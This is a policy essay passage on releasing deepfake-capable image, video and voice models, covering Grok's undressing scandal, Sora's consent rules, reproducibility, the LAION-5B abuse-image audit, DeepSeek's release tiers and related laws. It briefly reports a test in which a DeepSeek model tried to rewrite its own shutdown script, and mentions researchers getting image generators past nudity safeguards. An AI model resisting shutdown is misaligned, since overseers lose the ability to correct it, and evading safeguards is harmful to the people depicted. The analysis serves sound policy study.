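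Kamachee and colleagues included Grok in their November 2025 Reddit searches for comparison with the open video models. Grok accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results but a larger share of the ordinary ones, so it looked less of a problem than Wan. A few weeks later, people were using Grok's image editor on pictures of strangers thousands of times an hour.

xAI could at least change the tool for everyone, and it did so in steps. By 9 January only paying customers could use the account that replied to posts on X, and it seemed to have stopped making sexual deepfakes. But NBC News reporter Horvath and colleagues found that people could still undress strangers in the Grok app, on its website and in a separate tab on X. On 14 January X's safety team halted the editing feature, though paying users still had access to the tool. Requiring payment discourages casual abuse and leaves a record of who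 paid, but it also means that the company earns money from whoever remains.

Changing the model did not remove the images it had already made. Some victims told Fortune (2026) that X had not answered their complaints and that the images were still up. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on Grok's website. They came down after journalists asked about them.

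A host can also loosen a safeguard as easily as tighten it. In July, the British member of Parliament Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent protections into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). In October, the regulator Ofcom (2026) published an update on its own investigation of Grok.

### Sora 2's rules about likeness

OpenAI had set much stricter rules for Sora 2, a video generator with sound that it launched with a social app in September 2025. *Launching Sora responsibly* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a feature, later called "characters", that let people add their own face and voice. They could choose who else used their likeness, withdraw permission at any time, and see and delete any video that included it, even another user's unpublished draft. OpenAI said it took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not signed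 up.

Grok's users could alter a stranger's photograph without that person's consent, but on Sora people decided whether others could use their likeness. Like the consent checks on voice cloners, this safeguard works only on a hosted service. OpenAI could stop a likeness from being used in new videos because every video had to pass through its servers.

OpenAI later relaxed these rules. In March 2026, it announced in *Creating with Sora safely* that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends if they declared that everyone shown had agreed. An uploader could lie about this, whereas a voice cloner that requires a spoken statement at least needs something from the speaker. OpenAI said it applied stricter limits to these videos than to characters, and further limits to pictures of children, and that the videos would always carry a watermark when shared. It had also changed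 its rules on visible marks. All videos had one at launch, but by March OpenAI said only that "many" did.

Every Sora video had a C2PA record, and OpenAI kept private search tools that it said could trace a video back to Sora with high accuracy. A newspaper would have needed OpenAI's help to use them. OpenAI described what its rules were meant to do but did not show how often they worked. Still, the rules gave a person shown in a video far more control than any published model can.

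Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice OpenAI added to *Sora 2 is here* (2025). *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI closed it because it used too much computing power, so the closure doesn't mean that the consent rules failed. Sora may return in another form. In October, *消息称 OpenAI 计划"复活"Sora* (杨, 2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing handing it to a startup that makes tools for filmmakers. They had not agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would get the weights. If it did, it could write its own rules about using people's likenesses.

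### Hosted safeguards need constant repair

In October 2026 researchers reported that they could still get recent image generators from OpenAI and Google to produce nude pictures that the companies' safeguards should have blocked (gen-ai.news, *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes*, 2026). Earlier that year OpenAI had fixed a flaw in ChatGPT that allowed intimate images, after a security firm reported it, and the fix covered every later request.

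However, a company's newest model can have weaker safeguards than its last one. In spring 2026, the Brennan Center tested six hosted image generators by asking for pictures that supported false claims about elections. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) repeated the tests in October, shortly before the US midterm elections, and found real improvement at only one company.

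As a compromise, OpenAI said that month that ChatGPT would draw scenes of election interference, and images meant to discourage voting, as cartoons instead of realistic photographs. Users could still make political illustrations, but viewers would be less likely to mistake them for evidence. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, liked the idea but thought it provided little protection. The article's illustration was a watermarked ChatGPT image of someone destroying ballots.

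Only a host can introduce something like the cartoon rule two weeks before an election, but the rule covers a narrow set of pictures. In late October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator had produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of tests. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, chose requests that were likely to cause trouble, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. In December, NewsGuard found that OpenAI's tool would readily make fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders. A rule about discouraging voters would probably not have caught these.

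## What does restricted release cost research?

NewsGuard and the Brennan Center exposed weak safeguards in hosted image generators by sending requests and looking at the resulting pictures. An outsider who gets a fake ballot this way can't look inside the model to learn why the safeguard failed, and no one can repeat the test if the company replaces the model.

### Repeating a published result

To check a result, a second team needs the same model, the same test and enough detail to run it the same way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed about their main models. Twelve published tests of what their model could do, but only IBM and AI21 Labs included the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. Only IBM did this for a test of risks, and no company did it for a test of safeguards. So if a company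 reports that its filter blocks 99% of requests for nude pictures, outsiders probably can't rerun the test behind that figure.

The twelve did not include Midjourney, the only specialist image developer in the index. Stability AI didn't answer the researchers' invitation and NVIDIA declined it, so the index covers language models much better than the tools people use for deepfakes.

The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The drop may exaggerate how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers also added 55 new criteria, made some of the old ones stricter and scored a different set of companies. AI21 Labs is a clearer example of reduced disclosure, since it disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

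Withheld weights are only part of the reason results are hard to reproduce. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all published their weights but not the code and prompts for their tests. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) examined software-engineering studies that relied on commercial language models, and found that most of the obstacles to repeating them were ordinary faults in the research. Eight studies didn't name the model they used. The only obstacle specific to commercial models was that companies had retired some of them.

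### Models that change or disappear

Hosted models can be retired within months of being studied. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 hosted language models its researchers tested between 30 May and 11 June 2026 were gone by 17 August. Others can still check the analysis because the researchers saved the models' raw answers, but nobody can rerun the full experiment through the same service.

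The problem is probably common in medicine. Commercial models accounted for 77.7% of the language-model mentions counted in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), and OpenAI's models alone accounted for 65.7%. Peer review can take up much of the time that a company supports a model, so a method may be impossible to repeat by the time the paper is published. The percentages are approximate because the researchers extracted the mentions with a language model, which may have made mistakes.

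Both studies concern text, but media generators are withdrawn too. Since OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026, outsiders have been unable to repeat any test of its rules about likeness. Microsoft also withdrew VibeVoice, but a researcher with a saved copy can still run the same model. Solaiman and colleagues list this stability as a benefit of running a model locally.

A hosted model can also change during a study. Suppose one team sends an image generator 1,000 forbidden requests in March and gets 200 pictures, and another team sends the same requests in May and gets 50. The company may have improved its filter, or one of the teams may have made a mistake. The teams could find out which if the company labelled each version and said when it changed. Six of the 13 companies in the index, including Midjourney and xAI, disclosed no system for doing this.

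These changes are a nuisance for researchers, but hosting is useful because a company can make them. When xAI restricted Grok in several steps in January 2026, the people in the photographs needed the old version out of public use as soon as possible. A company could satisfy both groups by keeping retired versions available to approved researchers, although it would have to pay for the computing and guard against leaks.

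### Building a detector from outside

The Grover experiments showed that detector builders need thousands of examples, and preferably a copy of the generator. With open weights, they can make as many fakes as they like. They can also try a forger's likely methods, such as fine-tuning the model or playing a cloned voice over a bad telephone line.

Researchers who build detectors for fake media usually have to pay for fakes from a hosted service and stay within the company's limits. A cap on requests that hinders imitators may also stop these researchers from collecting enough fakes. For a model that is entirely private, such as Voicebox, they have only the clips its developer chose to publish.

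Researchers' lack of access to a model matters little while criminals can't use it either. The loss to research is greatest for popular hosted generators, because their output is widespread and nobody outside the company can examine their weights.

### Tests that break the rules

To test whether an image generator will produce a fake nude image of a real person, a researcher has to request one, which usually breaks the company's terms of use. The company may then close the researcher's account during the study or sue. Some researchers have therefore asked for a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who test a model in good faith.

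In 2025, Wan and colleagues added a criterion for whether a company discloses its policy on this. It is one of seven criteria on monitoring a model after release. IBM met all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. All four have released image or video generators.

Even under a clear safe harbour, a company that promises not to sue researchers could still close their accounts. It also couldn't give anyone permission to generate child sexual abuse images, which many countries forbid whatever the purpose.

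It is hard to say how much research the risk prevents. The index covers companies' promises but doesn't track what has happened to testers. NewsGuard and the Brennan Center published unflattering results anyway, but there is no record of the studies that researchers decided not to start. Researchers who use open weights don't risk losing an account. For example, the team that found ways around Stable Diffusion's filter in 2022 could work on its own copy of the model.

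Hosted access also hides why a model gave a particular result. Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface may include filters the user can't see, which give a misleading impression of the underlying model. If a tester asks for 100 nude pictures and gets none, the model may be unable to generate them, or a filter may have blocked them all. The difference would matter a lot if the weights leaked, because the leaked model would run without the filter.

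### Researchers without a rich employer

Google published its language model BERT in full less than six months before OpenAI announced GPT-2. EFF pointed out that researchers had already built a great deal on BERT, and feared that universities would lose such opportunities if other companies copied OpenAI's restricted release. EFF also doubted that any single organisation could judge the social effects of its own work objectively.

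A university can't easily replace a model that a company withholds. IBM told Wan and colleagues that Granite 3 8B, a fairly small language model, had cost about $10 million. Only $2 million of that went on the final training run, while $4 million went on preparing the data and the rest on experiments and later training. A good technical report might spare another laboratory some of the experiments, but the remaining work would still cost far more than most research grants cover.

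Companies can help by giving outside researchers free use of a hosted model. Five of the 13 disclosed a way to apply: Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer, which makes AI for businesses. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave some outsiders special access, along with rough numbers. Other companies may have helped researchers without saying so, but students have no way to apply to unannounced programmes.

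### What the LAION-5B audit needed

An important discovery about image generators depended on open data. LAION-5B, part of the LAION collection that developers used to train Stable Diffusion, was a public list of more than five billion links to images, with captions. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023).

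SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 such images. They used hashing, which reduces each image to a short code that investigators can compare with the codes of abuse images already known to the authorities, without having to look at the pictures. This method misses images that nobody has reported before, and the team checked only part of the dataset, so the true number was probably much higher.

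Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full LAION-5B collection had abuse material unless they "took some extraordinary measures to stop it". LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats the possibility that the collection contained such material. In Fortune (2023), Thiel called on model hosts to stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion that had no safeguards, particularly those that people often used to make abusive images. The observatory also asked people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned.

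Stable Diffusion's weights alone would not have led to this discovery, because they don't list the pictures the model learned from. Hosted access would have helped even less. OpenAI said it had filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data, but outsiders couldn't run Thiel's check on what was left. Most companies in the 2025 index were no easier to check. Eight of the 13 disclosed nothing about the size or make-up of their training data and let no outsider examine it.

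Thiel scanned only LAION's collection. According to a second article in Fortune (2023), other public datasets might also contain abuse images. Private datasets might too. LAION took the blame partly because it had let others inspect its data, and a developer who saw this could easily have concluded that keeping data secret was safer.

But publishing the collection also distributed links to the abuse images, and 21 months passed between the release and Thiel's report. A trusted inspector could have run the same comparison before release without passing the links to anyone, though only if LAION had invited one.

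### Is safety a pretext?

Critics of OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 suspected that the company wanted publicity. Others suspect that companies cite safety to protect trade secrets. OpenAI answered in 2019 that it was withholding the model as an experiment to give the field time to prepare. It then released the full model within nine months, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep it for profit. The release doesn't rule out publicity as a motive, since the alarming headlines had already appeared in February.

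Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice-cloning model, is better evidence of sincerity. OpenAI restricted it to a few partners while startups sold similar services, so the company presumably gave up some income. But a company may also restrict a model to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits, which are commercial reasons too.

Companies seem to withhold some information for reasons unrelated to misuse. A fraudster gains nothing from knowing how much electricity a model used in training, yet ten of the 13 companies in the index disclosed none of the main facts about environmental impact. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that fear of liability discourages them from reporting risks. They also report that, among the companies that declined to take part in the index, one said it wasn't an AI developer, another that this kind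 of transparency didn't suit firms with business customers, and a third that its team was too busy.

Disclosure also depended on who the customers were. The four companies that sold mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that served both businesses and the public. A business that builds a product on a model wants to know what it is buying. The difference is hard to explain if danger was the main reason for secrecy, although some of the more secretive companies also had more capable models and so perhaps more reason for secrecy. Writer kept its weights private and still scored 72, second only to IBM, so a developer can withhold a model and still disclose a good deal about it.

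All this is good evidence that companies keep many secrets for commercial reasons, but weaker evidence about any particular voice-cloning company, which may fear both fraudsters and competitors. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic and Google have defended some of their silence on security grounds, but both described how they protect their weights from theft, a subject on which one might expect them to say the least.

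The best evidence of a company's motive for withholding a model would be internal documents from the time of the decision. Without them, outsiders can check whether the company named the misuse it feared and said beforehand what would change its mind. Meta did neither for Voicebox. Outsiders can also check whether the company gave access to people who were neither competitors nor likely abusers, such as university researchers bound by a confidentiality agreement. If it refused them too, it needs some reason beyond the danger of publishing the weights. A company can sell hosted access to a model it calls "too dangerous to publish" and still be concerned about misuse, because a host can refuse requests and close accounts.

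Paris and colleagues describe complaints about "open-washing", in which companies advertise a model as open while restricting its use or withholding the training code and data.

Restricting a voice-cloning model may keep it from criminals even if the company's motive is profit, so proving self-interest would not settle whether the company should publish. The motive matters more when the company is the only source of information about how dangerous its model is.

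### Licences, vetting, samples and detectors

Developers can give researchers some of what they need without publishing everything to everyone.

| What the developer offers | Repeating results | Building detectors | Testing safeguards | Checking training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights under a research-only licence | Possible if the developer also shares the test | Possible for non-commercial researchers | Possible, including after fine-tuning | Not possible without the data |
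| Hosted access for vetted researchers | Possible for approved teams while the company keeps that version | Possible within the limit on requests | Possible if the agreement allows forbidden requests | Possible only if the agreement covers the data |
| A collection of samples | Others can repeat an analysis of the samples | Possible for the model and settings that produced them | Not possible | Not possible |
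| A detector without the generator | Others can repeat tests on existing recordings or pictures | Others can improve the detector but can't make new fakes to test it | Not possible | Not possible |

NVIDIA released Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, an image generator, on 25 November 2026. It published the weights and the code for running the model, but only for non-commercial research and evaluation (凤凰网, *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2*, 2026). Most open image models are diffusion models (Faisal, *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*, 2026), but NVIDIA's builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. A detector trained on diffusion images may therefore miss its output, and the release lets deepfake researchers test this.

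Restricted release makes it harder for outside researchers to check NVIDIA's best scores. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), the company's technical paper, describes a system that combines an image generator with other models, which plan the picture and choose the best of up to four attempts. On GenEval2, a test of how well pictures match their descriptions, the full system raised the score from 31.71 to 52.56 with the same generator. Faisal reports that only the generator is available for now. To check the higher score, researchers would have to rebuild the rest of the system, though the instructions and settings documented in the paper would help.

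A research-only licence also excludes some of the people who develop defences against fakes. NVIDIA's licence for another of its models defines non-commercial use as "research or evaluation purposes only", applies the same limit to adapted versions, and exempts NVIDIA and its affiliates. Under terms like these, a university could use the model to develop a detector, but a security firm couldn't use it to develop one for sale to banks. An anonymous forger would ignore the terms, so they protect NVIDIA's business much better than they protect people from fakes.

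The model is expensive to run even under a free licence. NVIDIA's reference setup uses four H100 processors, which would cost about $100,000 at the price Solaiman and colleagues gave in 2025. Most universities would have to rent the processors.

Vetted access suits research that needs something too sensitive to publish, such as a retired version of Grok or a company's training data. Its main weakness is that the company picks its own examiners. OpenAI chose only four partner institutions for GPT-2, and an academic whom a company turns down can't check the work of one it accepts. The public may also learn little from vetted access. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead companies to disclose information privately, and argues that this can't create enough trust by itself.

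Samples of a model's output are easy to share, and they remain available after a company retires the model. OpenAI's collection of GPT-2 text let people start building detectors before the full weights were public. But a developer's samples show the model's output under ordinary settings, while a forger may fine-tune the model or edit its output. Voice samples are harder to share than text samples because the developer should get consent from everyone whose voice it clones, and a detector builder may need thousands of different voices.

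When a developer publishes only a detector, journalists and banks can use it at once. Researchers can measure its false alarms without the generator by running it on recordings they know to be genuine. To measure how many fakes it misses, they need new fakes, including ones that somebody has tried to disguise. Only the developer can make those, so outsiders have to rely on the developer for the miss rate, which is the number that matters most to a person who receives a suspicious call.

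## Who decides what is released, and by what rules?

As of December 2026, the developer who reports a detector's miss rate still usually decides whether outsiders may have the generator too. Governments have outlawed some uses of deceptive media and begun to put duties on the people who make or host the tools, but they leave most decisions about publishing a paper or a model's weights to the laboratory that produced it.

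### Google's rules for synthetic voices

In 2019 a group at Google wrote a paper about a text-to-speech network that needed full training only once and could then learn a new speaker's voice from much less data. Google's *Responsible AI* describes how the company's reviewers decided whether the group could publish it. The reviewers thought the network might help people who had lost their voices to illness or surgery, but that someone might also use it to imitate a person and deceive others.

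The reviewers cleared the paper mainly because the network needed higher-quality recordings than an impostor could expect to find online, and because listeners could still tell its speech from the real speaker's. According to Google's slides on the case, the paper was publishable "with cautionary language".

These were good questions because they concern what an impostor would have to do. But by 2024, Voice Engine and VALL-E 2 had made both answers out of date. A review of this kind should have an expiry date, or at least a note of which discoveries would justify reopening it.

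A year later, senior technical and business staff based a company-wide rule on the case. Google reported that they approved synthetic speech for its products if users consented and the device had privacy and security protections, but refused to let anyone publish the models because of the risk of deepfakes and misinformation. Google had therefore made three different decisions about publishing a paper, offering a product and releasing model weights. The voice cloning it now sells, which requires a spoken statement of consent, still fits that rule.

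Any team at Google can ask for a review. According to Google's outline of the process, the reviewers look for precedents, and a council of senior executives decides cases that affect several products. Precedents make decisions more consistent, though a decision about a weak voice model could be a bad guide to a strong one.

The larger problem is that everyone in this process works for Google. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) reported that a reference to Google Translate's mistakes had been toned down in a paper on understanding foreign languages, and that, according to a source, company reviewers had asked for the change. The case shows why outsiders might hesitate to trust a company that reviews its own research for danger, though it did not involve deepfakes.

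Google's stated test for downloadable models is vaguer than its questions about the voice paper. *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (Google, 2024) states that the company releases models only when the benefits are significant and the risks of misuse are low or can be reduced. A company that weighs the benefits and risks itself could use such a test to defend almost any decision. Google (2024) also told a US government inquiry that there were no agreed criteria for deciding whether a model should be open.

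### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, which has published the weights of its main language models, adopted a more definite rule on 3 December 2026. Its policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models available only through hosted access.

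程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sets out the tiers. A model weaker than the best open-weight one is L1, and DeepSeek may publish it after ordinary checks. A model that equals or beats the best open-weight one but not the leading hosted ones is L2. Before publishing an L2 model, DeepSeek has to do the following:

- assess how close the model comes to "red lines", meaning outcomes the company considers unacceptable
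- apply safeguards, preferably ones that keep working after release
- test the model without its outer filters, and consider a staged release
- get approval from the company's ethics committee.

A model that equals or beats the leading hosted models is classified as L3. Its weights stay private unless the assessment shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

The table places an imaginary model, with invented scores out of 100 for dangerous ability.

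| Risk | Best open-weight model | Best hosted model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 85 | 62 | L1 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 55 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 80 | 68 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 60 | 40 | L1 |

The new model's average is 55, below the best open-weight model's 57.5, so a rule based on averages would allow its release. DeepSeek would apply the L2 conditions because of its manipulation score. If it scored 82 for manipulation, it would be L3. Real cases will be less clear-cut because the company relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

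If a rival then published a model that scored 70 for manipulation, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1, although its capabilities would not have changed. This shifting baseline makes marginal risk a poor rule for a whole field. DeepSeek partly allows for this by requiring staff to record a release's contribution to cumulative risk as well as its marginal risk, but the tier still depends on what competitors have released.

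A better feature of the policy is that hosting a model and publishing its weights need separate approvals, since the risks can differ greatly. In a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Concordia, argue that developers of open-weight models should set lower warning thresholds because they can't add protections after release. However, as ChinaTechNews describes it, DeepSeek's own test only removes the outer filters, which is milder than fine-tuning the model for misuse, as a determined abuser would.

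The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts when it thinks they are needed, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). The company has promised to keep the teams that test models separate from those that release them. It has also promised to state its reasons for each release, which is more than most developers of open video models have done. But it has not promised to publish the full analysis behind an L3 decision, which outsiders would most want to check.

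### Would the policy catch a deepfake?

*The Open-Source AI Revolution Is Starting to Hit a Wall* (Dellinger, 2026) describes harmful manipulation as persuasion or deception that could affect "mass populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Most deceptive media would fall outside that description. A flood of fabricated election videos could qualify, and so might a cloned voice that gets a finance director to wire millions, depending on who counts as a high-stakes decision-maker. A cloned-voice call to a worried parent almost certainly doesn't qualify, and neither does a fake nude picture of a classmate, which does its harm without persuading anyone.

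If the university laboratory with the thirty-second voice cloner adopted DeepSeek's policy unchanged, it would probably rate the cloner L1 on all four risks and publish it. Google's reviewers in 2019 would at least have asked whether a clip from the internet was enough to copy someone's voice.

Other companies have similar priorities. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reports that Google's AI laboratory added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which again covers large-scale influence in high-stakes settings. Alibaba recently announced steps to limit its models' use in cyberattacks, according to Dellinger. Its Wan video models dominated the sexual listings on Civitai.

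In 2019 Crootof proposed a list of factors for publication decisions that suits deceptive media better. The factors include whether harmed people would learn of the harm, could trace it to its source and would have any effective redress. For a woman whose face someone has used in a private chat group, the answer to all three is often no. A laboratory could add these questions to its review with very little extra work.

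Laboratories may not make the final decision about release. Tech Policy Press points out that the Chinese government could stop companies from releasing weights, and infers from the release of leading models such as DeepSeek V4 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

### What research institutions tried

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to spread responsibility beyond the laboratory. In its 2021 guidance, it asked researchers to disclose more about the possible consequences of their work, and research managers to review those consequences earlier and commend people who identify problems. It also asked conferences and journals to set up separate reviews of risk.

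Reviewing early is the most useful part of this advice, because by the time a conference considers a paper, the researchers may already have put it online with the code and weights. But the advice is voluntary, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of the arguments about GPT-2 and later models.

Researchers want to publish at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, so its organisers could set conditions for submissions. In 2020 they required every submission to include a statement of the work's broader impact, good and bad. About 9% of submissions left it out. The organisers also introduced ethics reviewers, who examined 13 papers out of more than 9,000 submitted. The organisers rejected four of these on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the researchers made changes, such as removing a dataset or discussing the risks more fully.

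So ethics review changed the outcome for some papers, but very few. The effect of the impact statements is harder to judge. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 of them and found that they varied widely in how specifically they described consequences, but there is no comparable count of models that anyone withheld or altered because of a statement. A researcher can write a paragraph about misuse in an hour but may lose years of citations by withholding a model.

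In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. A later version includes a question about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse, such as image generators. Researchers can answer "no" if they explain why.

Peer review is a sensible way to prompt a doctoral student who hasn't thought about how people might abuse a model. However, a conference can only reject a paper, and a company can release a video model without having a paper accepted. Peer review therefore probably has the least influence over the developers whose models people abuse most.

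### What other fields can lend

To find practices worth copying, Ovadya and Whittlestone looked at how other fields manage dangerous research, for example through biosafety levels, ethics boards and coordinated disclosure of software flaws.

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, which set precautions according to the danger of the organism and the work. Researchers can study a harmless strain on an open bench but need sealed suits or cabinets for Ebola, and they know the precautions before they begin. AI developers could also agree on precautions in advance, for example that any model able to imitate a stranger's voice from under a minute of speech needs a consent check and an outside test.

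DeepSeek's tiers resemble biosafety levels but differ in one important way. Ebola doesn't move down a level because another laboratory has let it escape.

Physical containment is a poor fit for generative models. Biosafety levels are mainly meant to prevent accidents inside a building, whereas most of the harm from a model occurs after its developer has deliberately released it. Containment is more relevant to hosted access and the protection of unpublished weights than to a decision to publish.

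University ethics boards approve research on human subjects before it starts. In the United States, a board must include at least one person from outside the institution and one who isn't a scientist. Both features would improve DeepSeek's committee. But under US rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the research among its risks. A board could therefore ask whether the volunteers who recorded speech for a voice cloner had agreed to it, while ignoring the people that criminals might later defraud. Laboratories could copy the membership and timing of these boards, but their own committees would also have to consider long-range effects.

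Coordinated disclosure, the practice of warning a software maker before publishing a flaw, works well for flaws in safeguards, though it can't repair the public's trust in familiar voices. If researchers discover that a hosted image generator will digitally undress people, the company hosting it can fix the flaw. AI Forensics warned Hugging Face before publishing its audit. The finder usually also sets a deadline for publication, often 90 days. The deadline matters as much as the warning, because without one a company could delay embarrassing research indefinitely.

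### Which laws reach the developer?

Most laws on deceptive media punish whoever makes or spreads the fake. Some now reach further back.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires or forbids | Effect on publishing weights and on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, labelling duties | Developers of generative systems, and people or organisations using them professionally | Developers must make output detectable as AI-generated, and professional users must disclose deepfakes | No ban on publishing weights. Open-source systems must comply, but systems made solely for research are exempt |
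| EU AI Act, ban on undressing tools | Developers and professional users | They may not supply or use systems to make intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Could stop some releases, with the same research exemption |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms for user content | People may not knowingly publish such images without consent, and platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | None on weights or research papers |
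| UK intimate-image offences | Individual users | People may not create, request or share such images of an adult without consent | None on weights, but a tester who makes an image of a real person needs that person's consent |
| California's AB 853, from January 2027 | Sites that offer generative systems for download | They may not knowingly offer systems that leave out provenance information | Restricts where people can publish some weights |

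The EU's labelling duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, though systems already on sale had until 2 December. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The duties are lighter for satire and art. A film-maker, for example, must disclose a deepfake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the film.

The Act regulates AI "systems", and according to its preamble, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. Someone who builds a face-swapping website is clearly supplying a system, but someone who uploads only a file of weights may not be. This distinction matters a lot for LoRAs, which do nothing until a user adds them to an image model.

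In May 2026, a few months after the Grok scandal, the EU agreed to ban undressing tools and gave companies until 2 December to comply. As agreed, the ban covers systems made for that purpose and systems supplied without reasonable measures to prevent that use. The second part could affect general image generators. A hosted service can comply by using filters, but it is much less clear what counts as reasonable for a model that people can fine-tune at home. Regulators might expect the developer to filter the training data and test how quickly fine-tuning restores the ability. The ban is days old, so it is not yet known how strictly regulators will apply it.

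Neither EU rule binds a teenager who makes a picture of a classmate for private amusement, because the Act's duties on users exclude personal, non-professional activity. That case is left to national criminal law. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce and publicly share manipulated intimate images without consent, when this is likely to cause serious harm.

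The US TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025, and platforms have had to meet its 48-hour removal deadline since May 2026. It covers AI-made pictures that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones, but it doesn't cover the models that make them. If someone uploads a LoRA of an actress with an explicit sample picture, the Act lets her demand that the host remove the picture but not the LoRA, which other people could use to make many more. The Act also doesn't make it an offence to create a fake without publishing it.

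UK law goes further with individual users. Sharing a real or fake intimate image without consent was already an offence. In early 2026 the government also brought into force offences of creating or requesting one, so prosecutors no longer have to prove that the person who made an image shared it.

The UK government also sought to restrict models themselves. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material. That November, ministers proposed letting approved developers and child-protection groups test whether models can produce such material. This permission would protect testers from prosecution for generating illegal images, which a company's promise of a safe harbour cannot do.

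Cloned voices get less attention in these laws. Fraud is already a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, US regulators ruled in February 2024 that existing limits on automated calls with artificial voices covered AI-generated voices. The ruling applies to callers but not to the developers of voice-cloning tools.

California's AB 853 comes closest to regulating publication, because it places requirements on platforms that host models. It requires labels but does not prohibit abusive content, so a host could comply while offering an undressing tool that labels every picture as AI-made.

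### The US government and open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. It wanted officials to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, and to be ready to act if the evidence changed. Google had complained to the agency's inquiry about the lack of agreed criteria.

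President Trump revoked the executive order behind that inquiry in January 2025. His *AI Action Plan*, published that July, encourages open-weight models and leaves decisions about release to developers. Like the earlier advice, it opposes government restrictions on publication, but it drops the proposal to monitor open weights and decide later whether to restrict them. The plan calls for officials to evaluate the most capable models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That list again omits intimate imagery, although the plan supports the TAKE IT DOWN Act and proposes ways for courts to deal with faked evidence.

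Senator Hassan's letter to Hugging Face of 30 July 2026, which the Joint Economic Committee released, shows how little Congress knew about the hosts. Hassan asked what review an image-editing tool had gone through before the public could use it, how many tools the company had identified as able to make non-consensual intimate imagery, and how many it had removed. Hassan also asked who is responsible for preventing misuse: the company, the person who runs the tool, the model's developer or an outside service provider. Hugging Face had until 20 August to answer.

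That question about responsibility is the best one in the letter. Each of the four can say the other three are responsible, and US law gives no clear answer. But a letter of this kind requests information and doesn't oblige Hugging Face to change anything.

### Free speech, enforcement and small developers

Advocates of free expression worry that rules against fakes will also lead platforms to remove lawful material. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform that deletes a picture in good faith is protected from liability, while one that wrongly leaves it up risks action by the Federal Trade Commission. The Act has no penalty for a false complaint and gives the uploader no formal way to contest one. A cautious platform will therefore delete a picture when it is unsure whether the complaint is valid. Congress could fix this defect by adding an appeal while keeping the 48-hour deadline for removal.

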